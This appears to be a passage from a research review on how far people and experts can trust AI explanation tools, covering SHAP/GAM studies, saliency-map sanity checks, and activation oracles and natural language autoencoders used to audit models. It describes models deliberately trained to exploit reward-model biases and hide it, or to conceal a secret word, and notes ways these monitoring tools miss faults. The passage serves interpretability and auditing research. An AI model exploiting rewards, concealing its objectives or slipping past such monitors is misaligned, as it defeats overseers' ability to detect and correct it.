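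The other users either asked for evidence or confirmation ("checking") or disputed the answer ("challenging"). In ShareChat, a collection of conversations that people had chosen to share publicly, the ratio of checking to challenging was 12% lower for answers with a preserved reasoning trace than for other answers. In WildChat, whose users had agreed to have their conversations collected, the ratio was 16% higher for answers with a trace.

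The two collections differ in their models, users and ways of recording the trace, any of which could explain the reversal. The data also can't show whether anyone read the reasoning. A user who disputes an answer may have found a bad step in the trace, which would make the trace a mediator, or may just have known that the answer was wrong.

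## How far can experts trust the tools that explain models to them?

Data scientists and AI researchers use explanation interfaces to find faults in a model before others rely on it. They know more about models than clinicians do, so we might expect explanations to mislead them less often.

### Data scientists and planted faults

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied data scientists using two popular tools. One displayed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature, so people can read the model directly. The other applied SHAP to a model made of many decision trees. Both models used 1994 US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000.

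The researchers interviewed six data scientists about common problems in their work, then built those problems into the task. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average in the data, as a careless analyst might when filling in missing values. The model's predictions then spiked at age 38. Eleven other data scientists at a large technology company explored the data and model with one of the tools.

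| Fault planted in the data | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| Missing ages filled in with the average | 4 of 11 |
| One type of employer listed under three names | 1 of 11 |
| Education included twice in different forms | 3 of 11 |
| Working hours grouped arbitrarily | 3 of 11 |

Participants noticed these faults only 11 times out of a possible 44, even though the researchers asked about each affected feature and counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing. They did better on two broader problems. Ten doubted that a model trained on 1994 data would work today, and eight saw that 20 misclassified cases were too few to show how to improve the model.

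Participants still rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One noticed the spike at 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense". Another reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". Both treated the tool as a trustee, the second because of its popularity.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists, who saw the same kinds of chart and had a tutorial. Only 5.6% could accurately describe what the score axis meant in charts of single predictions, and 1.9% could do so for each of the other two kinds. About half misunderstood the axis completely, and most of the rest partly described it or repeated its label.

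The researchers showed about half of the survey participants charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants had less confidence in the model than those who saw the genuine charts, but their confidence in the explanations was not detectably lower, so they apparently blamed the model for a fault in the tool. The rearranged names also made no detectable difference to how ready participants thought the model was for deployment. About two-thirds of all participants rated its readiness favourably.

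### Testing a tool on a broken model

Researchers can test an explanation tool by breaking the model and seeing whether the explanation changes. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) proposed a way to do this for saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that influenced a classifier.

1. Produce a saliency map for an image with the trained classifier.
2. Replace the classifier's learned weights with random ones. Researchers can do this for all layers at once, for one layer after another until none of the original weights remain, or for a single layer at a time.
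3. Produce a new map for the same image.
4. Compare the maps, for example by ranking the pixels in each by importance and correlating the two rankings.

Randomizing a classifier's weights erases what it learned, so if an explanation method still produces the same map, that map can't depend on what the classifier learned. A second test compares the original classifier with one trained on shuffled labels.

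*Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, did not depend on the model's weights or its training data, although both methods had performed well on other measures. Maps like these can't mediate an expert's trust in a model. Other methods do respond to changes in the model. In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021), the correlation between the original and new explanations from integrated gradients fell close to zero as soon as the researchers randomised the model's last layer.

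But the result can depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), researchers made images that each contained two objects, such as a shape and a digit. They trained one model to name the shape and another to name the digit, so they knew which object a good map should highlight. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the test.

The two-object test is more informative because it checks whether the explanation is right. A method that turned the weights into an arbitrary pattern would pass the original test, since the pattern would change with the weights. But researchers can only run the two-object test on artificial tasks where they already know what the model should be using.

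### Language models that describe activations

Some newer tools explain a model's internal state in sentences. As a language model processes text, each layer computes a long list of numbers, called activations, for each token (a word or part of a word). Researchers can train a second language model, here called the explainer, to describe the activations of the first, called the target model.

An activation oracle is an explainer that answers questions about a model's activations. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles for four target models, starting each oracle from a copy of its target. They used about a million examples with known answers. In more than half, the task was to give the words just before or after the activations. The others included questions about the target's instructions and yes-or-no questions, such as whether a film review was positive.

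1. Run the target model on a prompt and copy its activations from one layer, usually halfway through the model.
2. Write a question for the oracle, such as "What is the secret word?", with a placeholder for each activation.
3. Add the activations, rescaled to a suitable size, at the placeholders while the oracle processes the question.
4. Read the oracle's answer.

A natural language autoencoder needs no question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe the version developed at Anthropic. A "verbalizer" describes an activation in words, and a "reconstructor" then tries to recover the activation from that description alone. Training makes the average error as small as possible:

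$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\left[\, \lVert h - R(z) \rVert^2 \,\right]$$

Here *h* is the original activation, *z* is the verbalizer's description of it, and *R*(*z*) is the reconstruction. The researchers score the reconstruction on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect recovery. Their autoencoders scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This method doesn't require examples with known answers, so researchers can train it on ordinary text. But the training rewards any description that lets the reconstructor recover the activation, even a false one. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) argues that a good reconstruction therefore shows only that the description identifies the activation. Suppose a verbalizer wrote "measles" whenever, and only when, the activation represented dengue. The reconstructor could learn to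 turn "measles" back into the right activation, so the reconstruction would be perfect even though the description was always wrong.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the training objective requires a description to be readable or related to the activation's content. They begin training both models on summaries written by Claude, which keeps the descriptions in normal English. They also paraphrased descriptions and translated them into French, and the reconstructions were only slightly worse. This is good evidence against a code hidden in the wording, but a consistent error like "measles" would remain after translation.

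### Where does the explainer's answer come from?

Suppose an engineer asks an explainer which disease a medical language model (the target) is considering, and the explainer correctly answers "dengue". The target's activations may represent dengue. But the explainer could also have recovered the words "fever", "rash" and "recent travel" from the activations and inferred dengue from them. The engineer would then have a second diagnosis, but no information about the target beyond what was in the prompt.

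Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested these possibilities in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), using explainers that preceded activation oracles. They first gave models the original text and no activations. On factual questions in six categories, such as a country's currency, Llama 3 averaged 64% from the text alone, the same as a trained explainer with activations. Ministral scored 68% from the text alone, compared with 61% for the explainer.

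Next, they trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary copy of Llama answer the questions from the reconstructed text. This copy did at least as well as the explainer in four of the six categories. An explainer could therefore have answered many of these questions by recovering the text, although the result doesn't prove that it did.

To separate the explainer's knowledge from the target's, they invented people with a home country, a favourite food and four other attributes. They trained the target on biographies of these people, gave it prompts that named them, and asked the explainer about their attributes. They later taught the facts to the explainer instead of the target. The table gives the trained explainer's lowest and highest scores across the six attributes.

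| Invented facts | Target knows them | Explainer knows them | Explainer's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes that fit the person's name | yes | no, but can guess from the name | 1% to 72% |
| The same attributes, shuffled between people | yes | no | 0% to 8% |
| Made-up attributes | yes | no | 0% |
| Made-up attributes, roles reversed | no | yes | 12% to 45% |

An explainer that reported only information contained in the target would score zero in the last row. The explainer instead seems to have recognised the name and supplied facts of its own. The low scores in the second and third rows are harder to interpret, because the facts may have been difficult to find in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues point out that even a simple classifier trained on the activations reached only 25% in a related test.

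*Current activation oracles are hard to use* reports similar problems with the oracles that Karvonen and colleagues released. The researchers gave a target model maths problems that were either complete or lacked a necessary fact, and found 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that could appear in its reasoning in both cases. The model's internal state should have differed between the two cases even though the words were the same. The oracle gave both cases the same classification for 53 of the 54 passages and never identified the missing fact. In another test, about half of its answers were too vague or generic to be useful.

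They also asked about subjects that the Chinese model Qwen3 censors, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The oracle sometimes gave more of the censored information without activations than with them. It had started as a copy of Qwen3, so it already contained this information, and its further training had apparently made it more likely to state it.

### Developers' replies and better tests

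Karvonen and colleagues argue that more varied training helps. They repeated the test with shuffled attributes, so that neither the text nor the explainer's knowledge contained the answers. Their oracles for openly available models scored about 14%, compared with about 5% for untrained copies, and the oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 35%. So the oracles extracted some information from the activations, but most of their answers were wrong. The researchers acknowledge that an oracle often answers even when its confidence is low, because they never trained it to express uncertainty.

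They also tested oracles on models that had each been trained to help a user guess a secret word, such as "moon", without ever stating it. Oracles named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that looked inside the model.

*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* provides a cleaner test of where the answer comes from. The 2026 study gave the same text to models trained to conceal the word "moon", "ship" or "snow". An autoencoder that had not been trained on these modified models named the correct secret word at 14% to 27% of text positions. Since the text and the autoencoder were the same, only the activations could account for the different answers.

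Researchers have proposed several improvements. Li and colleagues suggest testing explainers on questions that they and the target would answer differently, to see whether the activations change the explainer's answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* reports modestly fewer vague and false answers after training on text the target wrote and on questions designed to require more than recovering nearby text. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes asking an oracle the same question repeatedly and keeping only answers that mostly agree. But an oracle can be consistently wrong. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, one kept suggesting "10" and "12" for arithmetic problems with answers as different as 138 and −8,369.

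The explanations that autoencoders generate also contain false claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the explanations often misdescribed the input text, and that these errors did not become rarer with training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred at several positions were more likely to be true. The researchers use these patterns to decide which claims to believe, but they could verify the patterns only for claims about the text, not for claims about the model's thinking.

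They therefore also test descriptions by intervening in the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme with "rabbit", the description of its activation mentioned a rabbit. They changed the rabbit to a mouse, reconstructed an activation from each version of the description, and added the difference to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. This is evidence that the description captured something that influenced the output. In a similar experiment, changing "reward" to "penalty" altered which numbers the model chose. Šekrst and Geld accept that this shows a causal connection, but argue that it doesn't establish that the activation was a "belief" about rewards.

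In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) built tests with known answers, including some about a writer's age group and native language. The model Qwen3-8B usually answered these more accurately from an autoencoder's descriptions than from the original text. The descriptions therefore made information available that the model could not report when asked directly. Rewarding true claims briefly at the end of training made the descriptions more accurate, but rewarding them throughout made the descriptions vague. Additional ordinary training improved some abilities and harmed others.

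A stricter test of an explanation is whether it helps someone predict what the model would do in a different situation. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), an AI agent, with or without a tool that reads activations, reads a transcript and predicts whether changing the prompt would alter the target model's behaviour. Bazzani and Mossing cite a test of this kind in which several such tools, including autoencoders, gave no advantage over the transcript alone. They suggest that activations may contain little information about how the model would behave under other conditions.

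### Finding a planted objective

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested whether an autoencoder helps an auditor find a planted fault. They used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained on fictional documents about biases in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One of these biases was a preference for chocolate in recipes. Further training taught the model to exploit the biases and hide that it was doing so.

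The auditors were AI agents, which had to discover that the model knew it was exploiting these biases. When the agents had no access to the training data, those with an autoencoder succeeded in about 12% to 15% of attempts, four to five times as often as those without one. Agents with access to the documents that had taught the model about the biases did well by searching them, and the autoencoder gave no further benefit.

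The autoencoder in this test started as a copy of the faulty model, so it also contained some information from the fictional documents. Any clue that leads to the fault is useful to an auditor, even if it comes from the autoencoder itself. But a clue from that source would be weaker evidence of what was happening inside the model when it added chocolate to a recipe.

### Does expertise reduce misplaced trust?

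The evidence that expertise helps is limited. In the survey by Kaur and colleagues, people with more machine-learning experience were less confident that the explanations (r = −0.17) and the model (r = −0.27) were reasonable. These correlations account for only about 3% and 7% of the variation, although Kaur and colleagues call them strong. They also combine people who saw genuine charts with people who saw scrambled ones, so they show that experienced people were more sceptical in general, not that they were better at telling good explanations from bad ones.

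Understanding the tool may matter more than years of experience. People who read the charts more accurately were less willing to deploy the model. The spike in the age chart worried one participant with two months' experience, while another with four years' experience saw no warning signs in scrambled charts. *From Human Explanation to Model Interpretability* (2021) reports that most of the ten machine-learning practitioners in its study used a new tool successfully but struggled with background concepts such as prior probabilities. It recommends good tutorials even for experienced users.

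Knowledge of the subject can also help, but in the bird-identification experiment by Morrison and colleagues, it protected experts much less from the AI's wrong predictions when those came with matching pictures.

The studies of activation explainers measure the tools' accuracy, but not how much researchers trust them. Some researchers are careful with the output, though. When Claude Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to an English prompt, the autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treated this as a hypothesis, searched the training data, and found English translations of foreign-language prompts paired with untranslated replies.

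Checking every warning this way limits the harm from false ones but doesn't help when the explainer fails to mention a fault. *When activation oracles learn not to read* describes fine-tuned oracles that failed to name a concept even though other methods could still find it in the activations. The oracles were usually confident in their wrong answers.

Auditors also have to choose a sample, because running an autoencoder on every token of a long transcript is impractical. If a secret appears in an explainer's descriptions at 14% of positions, and the positions are independent, an auditor who reads ten descriptions has a 22% chance (0.86<sup>10</sup>) of never seeing it. The risk is higher if the mentions are clustered in a part of the transcript that the auditor doesn't sample.
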